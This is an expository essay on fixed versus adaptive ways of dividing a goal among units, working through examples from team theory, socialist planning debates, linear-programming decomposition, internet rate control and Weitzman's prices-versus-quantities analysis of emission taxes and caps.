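# Fixed and adaptive ways of dividing a goal among agents and organisations

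## What it means to fix or adapt a decomposition

A decomposition is a way of splitting one goal into parts and assigning them to different units. A unit is anything that receives a part, such as a division of a firm, a hospital department, an AI agent, or a subagent that another agent starts for a single job. The centre is whoever divides the goal and assigns the parts. A government that wants lower emissions has to give power stations something they can act on, and a language model has to do the same for copies of itself when it divides a programming job among them. Banfield argued in *Ends and Means in Planning* that a planner may have to reduce a vague end to "operational" terms before that end can guide a choice in concrete circumstances.

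In a fixed decomposition, the centre divides the goal once, before the work starts, and leaves the parts alone while the work runs. In an adaptive decomposition, the centre or the units revise the parts during the work, as they learn more. They often follow a revision rule, which the centre sets in advance, for when and how the parts may change. *Multi-Agent Model Predictive Control* (Negenborn, De Schutter and Hellendoorn, 2009) describes one such rule from control engineering, the rolling horizon. A controller plans some steps ahead, carries out the beginning of the plan, measures the system again and replans. The plan changes in every round while the replanning procedure stays the same, so a scheme can be adaptive at one level and fixed at the level above.

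The choice matters because units usually have local information, meaning knowledge of their own circumstances that the centre lacks, and usually depend on each other to some degree. The value of one unit's decision then depends on what the others decide. Local information is a reason to let every unit decide for itself, but interdependence makes that risky.

### Two workshops and ten machine hours

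Suppose workshops A and B share a machine that runs for 10 hours a day. A workshop that gets h hours produces a gain of θh − h²/2, where θ measures how useful the machine is to that workshop on that day. The marginal gain, the rate at which the gain rises with machine time, is θ − h, so each further hour adds less than the one before. The overall goal is to maximise the two workshops' total gain.

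The centre expects θ to be 12 in both workshops and fixes 5 hours for each. If the forecast is right, each workshop gains 60 − 12.5 = 47.5, which makes 95 together, and no other split does better, because the marginal gain is 7 in both places. That common figure is the shadow price of machine time: what one more unit of a shared resource would add to the whole goal. (Strictly it is a rate. A full eleventh hour would add 6.75, since the marginal gain falls as the workshops use the hour up.)

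If θ turns out to be 16 in A and 8 in B, five hours each still yields 95 (67.5 plus 27.5). At that split, though, a little more time adds 11 per hour in A and only 3 per hour in B. Moving x hours from B to A changes the total by 8x − x², which is largest at x = 4, so the best split is 9 hours for A and 1 for B, with a total gain of 111. The equal split falls short of the best split by a quarter of the squared difference between the two values of θ, as long as that difference is 10 or less. The shortfall is 16 when the difference is 8, but only 1 when the difference is 2.

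The centre could have announced a price instead. At 7 per hour, a workshop that weighs its gain against the charge would use the machine until its marginal gain fell to 7, at θ − 7 hours. A would take 9 hours and B 1, which is the best split, even though the centre would have set the price in advance and never learned either θ. The price works because A's high θ and B's low θ offset each other, leaving the machine as scarce as the centre expected.

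The same price fails when both values rise together. If θ is 16 in both workshops, each wants 9 hours, for a total of 18, but the machine runs for only 10. The only price that would bring total demand down to 10 hours is a revised one of 11.

| θ in A and B | Gain from 5 hours each | Hours wanted at a price of 7 | Best split | Best gain | Price that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 12 | 95 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 95 | 7 |
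| 16 and 8 | 95 | 9 and 1 | 9 and 1 | 111 | 7 |
| 16 and 16 | 135 | 9 and 9 | 5 and 5 | 135 | 11 |
| 8 and 8 | 55 | 1 and 1 | 5 and 5 | 55 | 3 |

The crude rule of 5 hours each is exactly right in the last two rows, where the fixed price is badly wrong. When nobody can revise the rule or the price, the safer choice depends on whether the units' circumstances change in the same direction or in different directions. The choice between emission caps and pollution taxes raises the same question.

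To revise the split, someone must find out both values of θ and work out a new division, and the workshops must rearrange their day. When θ is 16 and 8, replacing the equal split gains 16. Revision is worthwhile if it uses resources worth 10, but if it uses resources worth 20, the centre should keep the equal split even though it knows that split is wrong.

The test is stricter when the centre must pay for an inquiry before it knows whether anything needs changing. Suppose that each workshop's θ is 16 or 8 with equal chance, independently of the other. The two values are equal on half of all days, when a revision gains nothing, and differ on the rest, when it gains 16. The average gain is 8, so a daily inquiry that costs 10 loses 2 a day on average, even though the gain exceeds the cost on every day when the values differ.

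### Four separate choices

What the centre sets, when it sets it, who may revise it and on what information are separate questions. Calling the quota of hours "fixed" and the price "flexible" conflates them.

The centre can give a unit a task, such as building forty chairs. It can also give the unit a local objective, which is a quantity to maximise or minimise. Or it can set a local constraint, a limit or requirement such as "at most 5 hours", which the unit must meet while choosing everything else for itself. A price changes the local objective. At a price of 7 per hour, the workshop maximises its gain minus 7 for every hour it takes.

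The centre can change a quota or a price as often or as rarely as it chooses. For example, it can set a quota at dawn and reset it at noon, or leave a price unchanged for a year. The price of 7 in the second row of the table is part of a fixed decomposition, even though the hours each workshop uses vary from day to day.

The workshops can also hold the power to revise the division. Starting from 5 hours each, A would pay up to 11 per hour for a little more time, and B would sell a little for anything above 3 per hour. If the centre lets them trade, they can reach 9 hours for A and 1 for B on their own. If only the centre may reset the quotas, it can reach the same split, but only after someone tells it both values of θ. A quota set from the forecast uses no local information, whereas under a price each workshop acts on its own θ without reporting it.

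### Means, ends and nearly decomposable systems

The usual picture of how a large goal becomes small ones comes from Herbert Simon. Simonsen (1994), in *Herbert A. Simon*, quotes the central passage of Simon's *Administrative Behavior*, in which goals form a hierarchy where each level is an end for the levels below it and a means to the levels above. For example, machine time is a means to making chairs, and chairs are a means to profit. Decomposing a goal means cutting this hierarchy at some level and giving a unit everything below the cut.

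Simon also listed weaknesses of this picture, two of which apply directly to the workshops. A chain of means and ends makes it hard to compare alternatives. Giving B 5 hours looks like a good means to profit until one considers what A would have done with four of them. The chain also gives too little weight to time, and one that held when the centre drew it up may no longer hold by the afternoon.

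Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, used the idea of a nearly decomposable system to explain where to divide a system. The parts of a nearly decomposable system have strong internal interactions and weak, though not negligible, interactions with each other. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run.

Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates its rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, every cubicle has a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have evened out, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature. Between those two points, one thermometer per room is enough to track the changes. Simon thought the boundaries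 between departments play much the same role as the walls between rooms.

If an organisation is like this, a fixed decomposition along its internal boundaries will work for a while, and occasional revisions will need only a summary of each part, like one thermometer reading per room. Simon's parable of two watchmakers also shows that interruptions destroy less work when the work is divided well. Both build watches of 1,000 parts, but one builds them from stable subassemblies of about ten. With a 1 per cent chance of interruption at each part, the other takes roughly 4,000 times as long per watch, because every interruption destroys everything assembled so far.

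Simon's other illustration is a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each. A blind search needs about fifty billion billion trials on average, but only about 500 if the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting. The entire reduction comes from the click, which lets the searcher find each dial's correct setting independently of the other nine.

In many problems, you can't tell whether one part of a solution is right without considering the others. *The Structure of Problem-Solving Knowledge and the Structure of Organisations* (Marengo, Dosi and colleagues, 2000) points out that a more powerful engine can make an aircraft worse if nobody adjusts the wings. The paper also gives an example with three yes-or-no choices. Answering "no" to all three pays 1, and changing the first to "yes" pays 2. From there, changing any one choice lowers the payoff, although "yes" to all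 three would pay 4. Three units that each control one choice therefore get stuck at 2. If one unit controls the second and third choices together, the search reaches 4 from any starting point.

Finer splits make the search faster. Testing every combination of N yes-or-no choices takes 2ᴺ trials, while settling them one at a time takes about N. But Marengo and colleagues show that with finer splits the units may never generate the best solution, let alone select it. They looked for perfect decompositions of standard test problems in which each element depended on only one or two others, and found almost none, because the smallest workable block contained all or nearly all the elements. They propose using a near-decomposition, which keeps the strongest links inside units, and accepting a good solution instead of the best one.

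That result gives some support to the claim in *Simon on complexity* (2013) that Simon's hierarchical view of social systems is significantly incomplete in light of later research on complex adaptive systems. A few weak links between parts do little harm, but if they connect all the parts, there may be no good way to divide the system.

### One goal, different information

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed the theory of teams, which Marschak (1955) began in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*. Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may base them on different information.

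In *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, Arrow (1982) describes the team problem as choosing decision rules for all members jointly and in advance to get the best expected outcome. Each rule may depend only on what that member will know. The rules are fixed, but the actions they produce vary with that knowledge. "Take θ − 7 hours" is such a rule, but it breaks Arrow's requirement that the rules keep the plan feasible even though nobody knows everyone's circumstances. "Take 5 hours" always meets that requirement.

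Arrow worked through a case where the best fixed rule is simple. Several managers each hold a different resource and know only their own supply. A joint product needs one unit of every resource, so whatever one manager sends beyond the smallest contribution is wasted. Each resource also has a less valuable use elsewhere. Under the best rule, every manager sends their supply up to a common ceiling and puts the rest to the other use. For two resources whose supplies are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, with an outside value of 0.3 per unit, the ceiling is 0.4 under Arrow's condition.

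In an adaptive version, the managers send signals about their supplies and the centre recomputes the ceiling. More informative signals raise the expected payoff but presumably require more resources. Arrow criticised the older literature on planning for seeking procedures that eventually reach the full optimum, as if information required almost no resources.

How much communication is worth having? Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, studied a model close to the two workshops. Enterprises with quadratic output functions share a scarce resource, and each also makes a local decision, such as its choice of technique. Groves and Radner compared no communication with three alternatives:

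- a single exchange, in which the resource manager announces a price and the enterprises reply with demands
- an exchange in which the enterprises send the resource manager full details of their production
- complete communication among everyone

The single exchange did exactly as well as sending full details. One number from each workshop can be enough. If both reply to a price of 7 by asking for 9 hours, a centre that knows the form of the gain function can infer that θ is 16 in both and assign 5 hours to each without trying a series of prices. Complete communication did better than the single exchange, but the percentage loss from doing without it shrank towards zero as the number of enterprises grew. Arrow and Radner (1979), in *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams*, reached a similar result for a wider class of production processes. Once the resource manager is fully informed, telling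 the process managers about one another has approximately no value in a large team.

Both results depend heavily on the assumption that circumstances are independent. If there are 1,000 workshops with 5 machine hours per workshop, and a separate coin toss sets each θ at 16 or 8, the high and low values nearly cancel. The price that matches demand to the available hours then stays within about 0.25 of 7 on 19 days out of 20, so there is little reason to revise it. But a shock that raises every θ at once brings back the earlier shortage, with 18 hours demanded for every 10 available, however many workshops there are.

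Finding the best rules can also be hard. Radner proved that simple linear rules are optimal when the uncertainty follows a normal distribution and costs are quadratic. But *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* recounts that Tsitsiklis and Athans later proved the general problem NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

### When meeting every part guarantees the whole

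A fixed decomposition is sound for a goal if the whole goal is certain to hold whenever every unit meets its part. Limiting each workshop to 5 hours is sound for the goal of never using more than 10 machine hours, whatever θ turns out to be, but not for the goal of maximising total gain. The fixed price of 7 does not guarantee even the 10-hour limit.

Karimadini and Lin (2009), in *Synchronized Task Decomposition for Cooperative Multi-agent Systems*, defined the idea precisely for tasks that consist of sequences of events. Each agent takes part in some of the events, and its subtask is the whole task with the events it cannot see deleted. The decomposition is sound if the agents, following their own subtasks and synchronising on shared events, can together produce exactly the behaviour the original task allows.

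The counterexample needs only two events. Suppose one robot must drill a panel before another paints it. The drilling robot's subtask is "drill" and the painting robot's is "paint". Both can do exactly as told and the paint may still go on first, because neither subtask specifies the order. A requirement that exactly one of the robots should act fails in the same way. Adding an event that both robots observe solves the ordering problem. The drilling robot signals when it has drilled, and the painting robot waits for the signal before painting. This decomposition is still fixed, but it now includes a communication step.

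Karimadini and Lin give necessary and sufficient conditions for dividing a task between two agents. If neither agent can decide the order of two events, or choose between them, from what it observes, the whole task must allow either outcome. The agents' combined interpretation of the task must also allow exactly the sequences that the task permits. For larger groups, their method splits the task step by step. Success at every step is sufficient for a sound decomposition, but not necessary.

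### Gaming

Team theory assumes that members share a goal, so none of them has a reason to mislead the centre. Groves observed in *Incentives in Teams* (1973) that members of real organisations may pursue quite different objectives, especially when their leaders lack the information to monitor them. This can lead to gaming, in which members meet the letter of a local objective or constraint at the expense of the whole goal.

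Revising the split can give a workshop a reason to misreport. Suppose θ is 12 in both workshops, and the centre tells each to maximise its own gain. It then asks each for its θ and divides the hours accordingly. If A claims 16 and B tells the truth, the centre gives A 7 hours and B 3. A's gain rises from 47.5 to 59.5, and the total falls from 95 to 91. Under the fixed split, A's claim would not have changed the hours or the gains.

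Charging for machine time removes managers' reason to exaggerate but gives them a reason to understate. Suppose the centre sets the price from the reports and A claims a θ of 10. The price drops from 7 to 6, and A receives 4 hours. After paying, A keeps 16, compared with 12.5 for an honest report, while the total gain falls by 1. Groves and Radner note that one of them had found definitions of profit that would lead managers to follow the team's rules voluntarily. In those definitions, the price depends on the quantity each manager receives, much like a quantity discount.

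## Planning an economy by targets and by prices

Between the world wars, economists argued about whether a state that owned the factories could decide sensibly what to produce. Ludwig von Mises thought it could not. Arrow (2008), in *George Dantzig in the development of economic analysis*, recalls that one of Mises's main objections was that planners could never collect all the necessary information in advance.

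In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936), the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed that a central planning board announce prices and let the managers of socialist firms decide what to buy and make at those prices. The board would then raise the price of anything in short supply, lower the price of anything in surplus, and repeat this until supply met demand.

Andreff (2026), in *Edmond Malinvaud and the theory of decentralised planning*, explains that the board would set prices this way only for producer goods, such as steel and machines. Households would still choose what to buy, and workers would still choose their jobs, in real markets. Langbert, a critic of the scheme, quotes Lange's statement that the board would impose rules on managers instead of having them maximise profit. One rule was to use the cheapest combination of inputs, and another was to expand output until the cost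 of one more unit equalled its price. Prices would keep changing, while the managers' rules and the board's rule for revising prices stayed fixed.

Andreff's version of the revision rule sets the new price at the old price plus ρ times the excess of demand over supply, or at zero if that sum is negative. On a day when θ is 16 in both of the two workshops, they ask for 18 machine hours at a price of 7, but the centre has only 10. If ρ is 0.25, the price rises to 9, then 10, then 10.5, and each round halves the remaining distance to 11, the price at which demand equals supply. If ρ is 1, the price jumps to 15, demand falls to 2 hours, the price drops back to 7, and the cycle repeats forever. The centre therefore needs some idea of how strongly the workshops respond to price to know how large a step it can safely take.

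Lange meant the board to run these trials in the working economy, where each round can affect the next in ways the formula omits. The Hungarian planning economist Kornai (1975) pointed out in *Mathematical Planning of Structural Decisions* that unsold goods add to the next period's stocks, and that buyers who go without may come back later or switch to something else. Most formal procedures ignore these effects and start every round afresh.

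### Knowledge of time and place

Friedrich Hayek's objection to central planning was more about information than arithmetic. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that no single mind knows every preference and every available resource, because this knowledge exists only in scattered and often contradictory pieces held by different people. If one mind did know all of this, logic alone would determine the best use of the resources.

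Hayek had in mind local facts such as an idle machine, a skill that an employer could put to better use, or a surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supplies. A shipper who fills the empty holds of tramp steamers makes a living from knowing such facts. Hayek gave two reasons why a central planner would struggle to collect them. They go out of date quickly, and in Hayek's view economic problems arise only because circumstances change. They also disappear in statistics, because statisticians have to lump together items that differ in location and quality, and a particular decision may depend on those differences.

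Hayek rejected the idea that the details of an economy average out, as they do among 1,000 workshops whose circumstances vary independently. He argued that an economy has too few elements for accidents to cancel out, and that totals stay steady because people keep making deliberate adjustments, with B stepping in at once when A fails to deliver. A planner who sees only the totals does not see these adjustments.

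The "man on the spot" also needs some information about everyone else's situation, which Hayek argued he could get from prices. If someone finds a new use for tin, or a source of tin disappears, the price rises and tin users buy less, most of them without needing to know which of the two happened. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too, and the adjustment spreads to people who have never heard of the original cause.

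Lange wanted prices too, so this argument counts more against a board that collects statistics and sets quantities than against Lange's board. Hayek's essay mentions Lange only in passing. Two objections to Lange's scheme remain. Hayek noted that prices work less well as they become more rigid, and a board that revises them in rounds will usually lag behind traders who can change theirs on the spot. The board also has to decide how many different goods to price. Andreff reports that the most detailed input-output table in Soviet planning covered 110 industries and 110 commodities. A board working at that level might set one price for all screws and be unable to tell that one size had run short. But a board that revised its prices every month might do tolerably well with electricity or standard grades of steel.

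### Eight tons of steel

Linear programming gave economists an exact version of the exchange between a board and its firms. A linear programme maximises a total, to which each unit of output adds a constant amount, within linear limits. George Dantzig devised the simplex method for solving these problems in 1947, and economists recognised its "dual variables" as prices. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had formulated the problem by 1939, but according to Arrow, the Soviet authorities stopped the work because it resembled "bourgeois" economics.

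Dantzig and Wolfe (1960), in *Decomposition Principle for Linear Programs*, showed how to solve a large linear programme by alternating between small programmes for its parts and a coordinating programme. The method suits problems in which most constraints apply to a single part and a few link the parts.

Suppose a centre has 8 tons of steel for two plants, and each unit of output takes one ton. Plant 1 earns 3 per unit, plant 2 earns 2, and neither can make more than 6 units. Anyone who sees all these numbers can find the best plan, which is 6 units from plant 1 and 2 from plant 2, for a total of 22. A ninth ton would go to plant 2 and add 2, so the shadow price of steel is 2. The centre, however, knows only how much steel it has. It begins with the one plan it can be sure of, in which both plants make nothing, and proceeds as follows:

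1. The centre posts a steel price of 0, since nobody is using any yet. Each manager maximises earnings minus the charge for steel, and each proposes to make 6 units. The managers also report how much steel their plans need (6 tons each) and what they would earn (18 in plant 1 and 12 in plant 2).
2. The two plans together need 12 tons. The centre looks for the best mixture of these plans and the idle ones it started with. It takes all of plant 1's plan and a third of plant 2's, which uses 8 tons and earns 18 + 4 = 22.
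3. With one more ton, the centre could adopt another sixth of plant 2's plan, worth 12/6 = 2. It posts 2 as the new price.
4. Plant 1's manager now keeps 1 per unit after paying for steel and proposes 6 again. Plant 2's manager keeps nothing at any level of output. Neither has a new plan that would raise the total, so the centre stops.

The centre learned one plan from each plant and kept both, but it never learned either plant's capacity directly. In a larger problem it would keep collecting plans for many rounds and choose the best mixture of all the plans received so far.

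Lange's board keeps no such record, and it would never solve this problem. Suppose it starts at a price of 1.9 and moves the price by 0.1 for every ton of excess demand or supply. At 1.9 each plant orders 6 tons, which is 4 too many in total, so the price rises to 2.3. Plant 2 then orders none and 2 tons go unused, so the price falls to 2.1. The same thing happens there, the price returns to 1.9, and the cycle repeats. Plant 2 orders 6, 0 and 0 tons over the three rounds, which averages to the right amount of 2 tons, but it never orders 2 tons in any round.

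### A price that fits the plan but does not select it

When the calculation ends, the centre has to tell plant 2 to make 2 units as well as post the price of 2, because the price alone doesn't settle how much the plant will make. At 1.99, plant 2's manager would make 6 units, and at 2.01 none. At exactly 2, any output from 0 to 6 earns the manager nothing, so the manager has no reason to prefer 2 units to 5.

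Baumol and Fabian (1964), in *Decomposition, Pricing for Decentralization and External Economies*, explained the decomposition method as a way for a firm to leave decisions to its divisions. They found that it can supply suitable internal prices even when one division's activity helps or harms another. But they also showed that in many cases no prices would lead divisions, each deciding independently, to the choices that are best for the whole firm.

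A later paper, *A Note on the Possibility of Decentralization in a Model of Allocation*, rejects their statement that the optimum for a whole economy will not in general be an optimum for each sector. The steel example suggests that whether the statement is right depends largely on how one reads it. At a price of 2, making 2 units is one of plant 2's best choices, so the overall plan is also an optimum for plant 2. But plant 2 has infinitely many equally good choices, and the price alone gives the manager no reason to pick that one.

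The workshops did not have this problem because each extra hour added less than the one before, so a price of 7 corresponded to a single number of hours. With constant earnings per unit, a tiny change in price can move a manager from full capacity to nothing. Increasing returns cause even more trouble. If plant 2 had to run at 6 units or shut down, the centre could not adopt a third of its plan. The best total would fall to 18, and no price would bring the plants' orders to exactly 8 tons. The French economist Edmond Malinvaud, whose planning models Andreff describes, had to assume that returns do not increase. He admitted that this assumption fitted poorly with planning, because planners often aim for increasing returns.

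### Sending quotas and receiving prices

In *Two-Level Planning* (1965), Kornai and Liptak reversed the direction of the messages. The centre sends each sector a quota of a resource, and the sector replies with its shadow price for that resource. Kornai modelled this on Hungary's existing routine, in which the planning board drafted provisional targets, the sectors made counter-proposals, and the board revised its draft.

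Suppose the centre gives each of two plants 4 tons. Plant 1 reports a shadow price of 3 and plant 2 reports 2. The centre works out an extreme allocation, which gives all 8 tons to plant 1 because its price is higher, and averages it with the original allocation. The new quotas are 6 tons for plant 1 and 2 tons for plant 2.

This is already the best plan, but the centre cannot know that yet. If every ton were worth the 3 that plant 1 reported, 8 tons would bring in 24, and the plants are earning 22. The scheme always provides an upper and a lower figure like these. The gap between them is the most that further revision could gain, so the centre can stop once the gap is smaller than a tolerance it chose beforehand.

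With a quota of 6, plant 1 has the reverse of plant 2's problem. Its sixth ton adds 3, but a seventh would add nothing because the plant is at capacity, so plant 1 can correctly report any shadow price from 0 to 3. Suppose it reports 0. The scheme averages the reports as well as the quotas, so plant 1's price becomes 1.5, which makes steel look more valuable in plant 2. The centre then averages in an allocation that gives plant 2 all the steel. This returns the quotas to 4 and 4 and lowers the total from 22 to 20.

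Later rounds approach the optimum again, but with fluctuations, as Kornai acknowledged, whereas under the Dantzig–Wolfe method the total never falls from one round to the next. The fluctuations arise because a shadow price holds only within a certain range. For the two plants together, an extra ton of steel is worth 3 while the supply is below 6 tons, 2 between 6 and 12 tons, and nothing beyond that. Lacaze (1978), in *Two Linear Decentralized Procedures*, treated this as the main difficulty with the quota scheme and proposed two alternatives that use each price only within its valid range.

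Kornai's group accepted the fluctuations for practical reasons. The centre only had to compare and average numbers, which it could do without an electronic computer. Even so, the scheme converged too slowly. The group's experimental calculations for the 1966–1970 plan involved about 2,000 equations, too many for any computer available to it to solve directly, and the Dantzig–Wolfe method was also slow. The group settled for an approximate procedure that improved on an existing plan. Kornai warned readers that if one algorithm needs fewer rounds than another, this shows only that it is a better computing method, not whether a board should set prices or quotas.

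A planning office can't exchange hundreds of messages with its sectors. Kornai thought it could expect two to four exchanges at most while drawing up a medium- or long-term plan, and Malinvaud also allowed for only a few. According to Arrow, none of these proposals was used significantly in national planning on either side of the Iron Curtain.

### Soviet targets and the ratchet effect

Planners in the Soviet bloc sent quantities down and received reports back, but the reports were not shadow prices and the process did not converge on an optimum. According to Andreff, Malinvaud judged that the planners at best achieved a minimum of consistency between supply and demand for their highest-priority goods.

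Kornai described how this worked in Hungary before its economic reform of 1968. The annual plan set detailed targets for production and for the allocation of materials. Each ministry divided its part among industrial directorates or trusts, which divided theirs among enterprises. Since managers wanted plans they could easily fulfil, they asked for more resources than they needed and promised less than they could deliver. The centre knew this and set "tense" plans to get the most out of them, so information was distorted in both directions. Andreff likewise reports that Soviet-type enterprises widely misstated their technical possibilities to planners, and that very demanding questionnaires encouraged false answers.

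Managers also had to think about the following year, because planners tended to raise a factory's target after a good year. Economists call this practice the ratchet effect. Joseph Berliner's *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957) described it, drawing on interviews with people who had left the Soviet Union.

Suppose a factory can make 110 units in a good year and 100 in a bad one, both equally likely, and its target is 100. The manager gets a bonus of 50 for meeting the target and 1 more for every unit above it. Making 110 in a good year earns the manager an extra 10. But if the planners then raise the target to 110, the manager has an even chance of missing it the next year and losing the 50, an average loss of 25. The manager does better to make 100 and conceal the spare capacity.

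If the planners could bind themselves to a target of 100 for several years, the manager would make 110 whenever possible. The fixed decomposition outperforms the adaptive one in this example because, under the adaptive one, a good result raises the manager's next target. But the planners would have to keep paying bonuses on a target that they know is too easy, and they may find it hard to convince managers that they will leave it alone.

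A target can also measure the wrong thing. The usual illustration is a cartoon from the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil*, in which a nail factory fulfils a target set in tons by making one gigantic nail. The cartoon is a joke and isn't evidence that factories gamed their targets.

### What faster computers would change

Ordinary software now solves linear programmes with millions of variables, so the computing limits that held up the Hungarian planners have gone. Faster calculation does not answer Hayek's main objection to central planning, which was that no planner could possess all the necessary data. He had already conceded that the calculation was a matter of logic for anyone who did.

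Kornai had faced the same hope in the early 1970s and borrowed a name for it, "Computopia". Some enthusiasts wanted computers to work out detailed production orders, while others wanted them to work out prices and leave firms to maximise profit. Kornai argued that both ideas rested on the same five assumptions: everyone behaves rationally, interests do not conflict, people pass on information honestly, planners face no uncertainty, and fully reliable planning methods exist. More computing power may help with the last assumption but does little for the other four. For example, if plant 2's manager claims to earn 4 per unit instead of 2, even a perfect computer will assign 6 tons to plant 2 and 2 to plant 1, and the true total will be 18 instead of 22.

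Kornai also found that adding or removing one constraint, or changing the objective, could abruptly shift the computed shadow prices. A series of runs with one model could produce dozens of different prices for the same resource, and it was unclear which a planner should impose on firms.

There is a better case that computers weaken Hayek's argument about reporting. Through stock records and machine sensors, a central planner can now learn within seconds some of the facts Hayek listed, such as which equipment is idle and where there is surplus stock. This helps where someone has decided in advance what to measure and nobody gains by falsifying it. It helps much less with knowledge that people never put into words, or put into words only when a decision forces them to.

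*Janos Kornai*, a study of the economist's career, finds it paradoxical that Kornai, who designed the best improvement to Lange's model, came to lean towards Hayek's view. He still wanted models to guide large investments over several years, with the market regulating daily production. A handful of exchanges might be enough to plan these investments, since the decisions change slowly and a few large projects account for much of their effect.

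### Prices on the internet

Repeated price adjustment has worked well for allocating capacity in communication networks. In *Rate Control for Communication Networks* (1998), Frank Kelly, Aman Maulloo and David Tan treated the network as one maximisation problem. A sender with weight w that transmits at rate x contributes w log x to the total. No link may carry more than its capacity. Because of the logarithm, each equal increase in a sender's rate adds less to the total than the one before.

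Each link sets a price that rises with its load. A sender adds up the prices of all the links on its route to get p, then changes its rate x in proportion to w − xp, where xp is its total charge and w is its target charge. It speeds up when the charge is below w and slows down when it is above, until it settles at x = w/p. At that rate the sender's marginal gain, w/x, equals the price, which is also the condition for the best overall allocation.

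Suppose two links in a row can each carry 6 units of data per second. One sender uses both links, and two others use one link each, all with a weight of 12. The system settles when each link has a price of 3. The senders with short routes then transmit at 12/3 = 4, and the one with the long route, where the prices add up to 6, transmits at 12/6 = 2, so both links are exactly full. If the sender that uses only the first link drops out, that link has spare capacity and its price falls to 0. The price of the second link rises to 4, and the two remaining senders each transmit at 3 without needing to know that another sender has left.

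Kelly and his co-authors proved that the rates converge from any starting point to a single allocation. This allocation is the best one for a version of the problem in which steeply rising prices replace the hard limits on capacity. TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic, works similarly without charging money. A sender gradually speeds up, then cuts its rate when packets of data go missing, so lost packets act as a rough price.

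Networks avoid most of the difficulties Lange's board would have faced. Because each sender gains less from each further increase in its rate, a given price corresponds to one rate, and no sender ends up in plant 2's position. A link can measure its load directly in identical units, so nobody has to compile statistics or trust a report. Feedback usually takes a fraction of a second, which allows thousands of rounds in the time a ministry needs to circulate one draft. Mistakes are also easy to correct, since a sender can transmit a lost packet again.

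If senders react strongly to out-of-date prices, their rates can still swing back and forth, much as the workshop price did when ρ was 1. The scheme also depends on most senders running software that follows the rule, because a sender that ignores lost packets can take capacity from those that slow down.

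## Taxes and caps on emissions

A power station cannot respond to new prices as quickly as a computer on a network. Fitting filters or switching from coal to gas takes years, and the owner cannot recover the money if the government changes the policy. A government that wants lower emissions therefore has to choose a tax or a cap before it knows what the cuts will cost, and then keep that choice for some time.

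A tax changes each firm's local objective, and a cap is a local constraint. If the government knew every cost and benefit, it could reach the same result with either. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which does better when the government lacks that knowledge. He thought most Western economists had at least a vague preference for prices, such as taxes, but he saw little theoretical basis for it, because setting the right price takes exactly the same information as setting the right quantity.

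### Deriving the advantage of a price

Let q be the amount by which a firm cuts its emissions, and let q̂ be the cut at which the government expects marginal cost and marginal benefit both to equal p. The government can order a cut of q̂ or charge a tax of p on each tonne the firm still emits. The true marginal cost is p + u + C″(q − q̂), where C″ is the slope of marginal cost and u is a shock with mean zero and variance σ² that only the firm observes. The true marginal benefit is p + v + B″(q − q̂), where B″ is negative and v is a separate shock.

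1. Under the cap, the firm cuts q̂ whatever u turns out to be.
2. Under the tax, it cuts until its marginal cost equals p, which happens at q̂ − u/C″. Call the difference from the cap d, so d = −u/C″.
3. That difference changes the benefit by (p + v)d + B″d²/2 and the cost by (p + u)d + C″d²/2.
4. Subtracting the second from the first and substituting for d gives u²/(2C″) + B″u²/(2C″²) − uv/C″.
5. If u and v are independent, the last term averages zero, and the average of u² is σ². The advantage of the price is then Δ = σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²).

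The formula combines a gain and a loss. The gain, σ²/(2C″), is the money the firm saves by cutting less in expensive years and more in cheap ones. The loss arises because the total cut varies from year to year, and it is larger when marginal benefit is steeper. The price works better than the quantity if marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit, and worse if it is flatter.

Suppose q̂ is 10 tonnes, p is €20, C″ is 2, and u is equally likely to be 2 or −2, so σ² is 4. When u is 2, the firm facing the tax cuts 9 tonnes instead of 10 and saves €21, the average of its marginal costs of €22 at 10 tonnes and €20 at 9. If B″ is −1, the tenth tonne would have been worth €20.50, so the smaller cut is better by €0.50. When u is −2, the firm cuts 11 tonnes. The eleventh tonne costs €19 and is worth €19.50, so the larger cut is also better by €0.50. If B″ is −3 instead, the tenth tonne would have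 been worth €21.50 and the eleventh is worth only €18.50, so the tax does €0.50 worse than the cap for either value of u.

| B″ | Cut under the cap | Cut under the tax | Best cut | Advantage of the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10 | 9 or 11 | 9.33 or 10.67 | €0.50 |
| −3 | 10 | 9 or 11 | 9.6 or 10.4 | −€0.50 |

Both instruments miss the best cut in every case. The cap doesn't respond to the shock at all, and the tax makes the firm respond too much, because the firm ignores how the benefit changes as it cuts more or less.

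### What the formula assumes

The derivation treats marginal cost and marginal benefit as straight lines near q̂, which is reasonable if the uncertainty about marginal cost is small. It assumes that shocks move these lines up or down without changing their slopes, and that the firm maximises profit and knows its own costs by the time it acts. It also assumes that the government sets a single price or quantity and cannot revise it during the period. Weitzman pointed out that the choice between price and quantity would not matter if the government could adjust either one continually and firms responded immediately.

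Setting a quantity also becomes more attractive compared with setting a price when the government doesn't know how strongly firms will respond to a price. The same is true when marginal cost is nearly flat, as with the steel plants, whose orders jumped at the slightest change in price. Weitzman's extreme case is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft. Ordering airlines to supply them would be wasteful, but less dangerous than announcing a price and hoping that the right number turned up.

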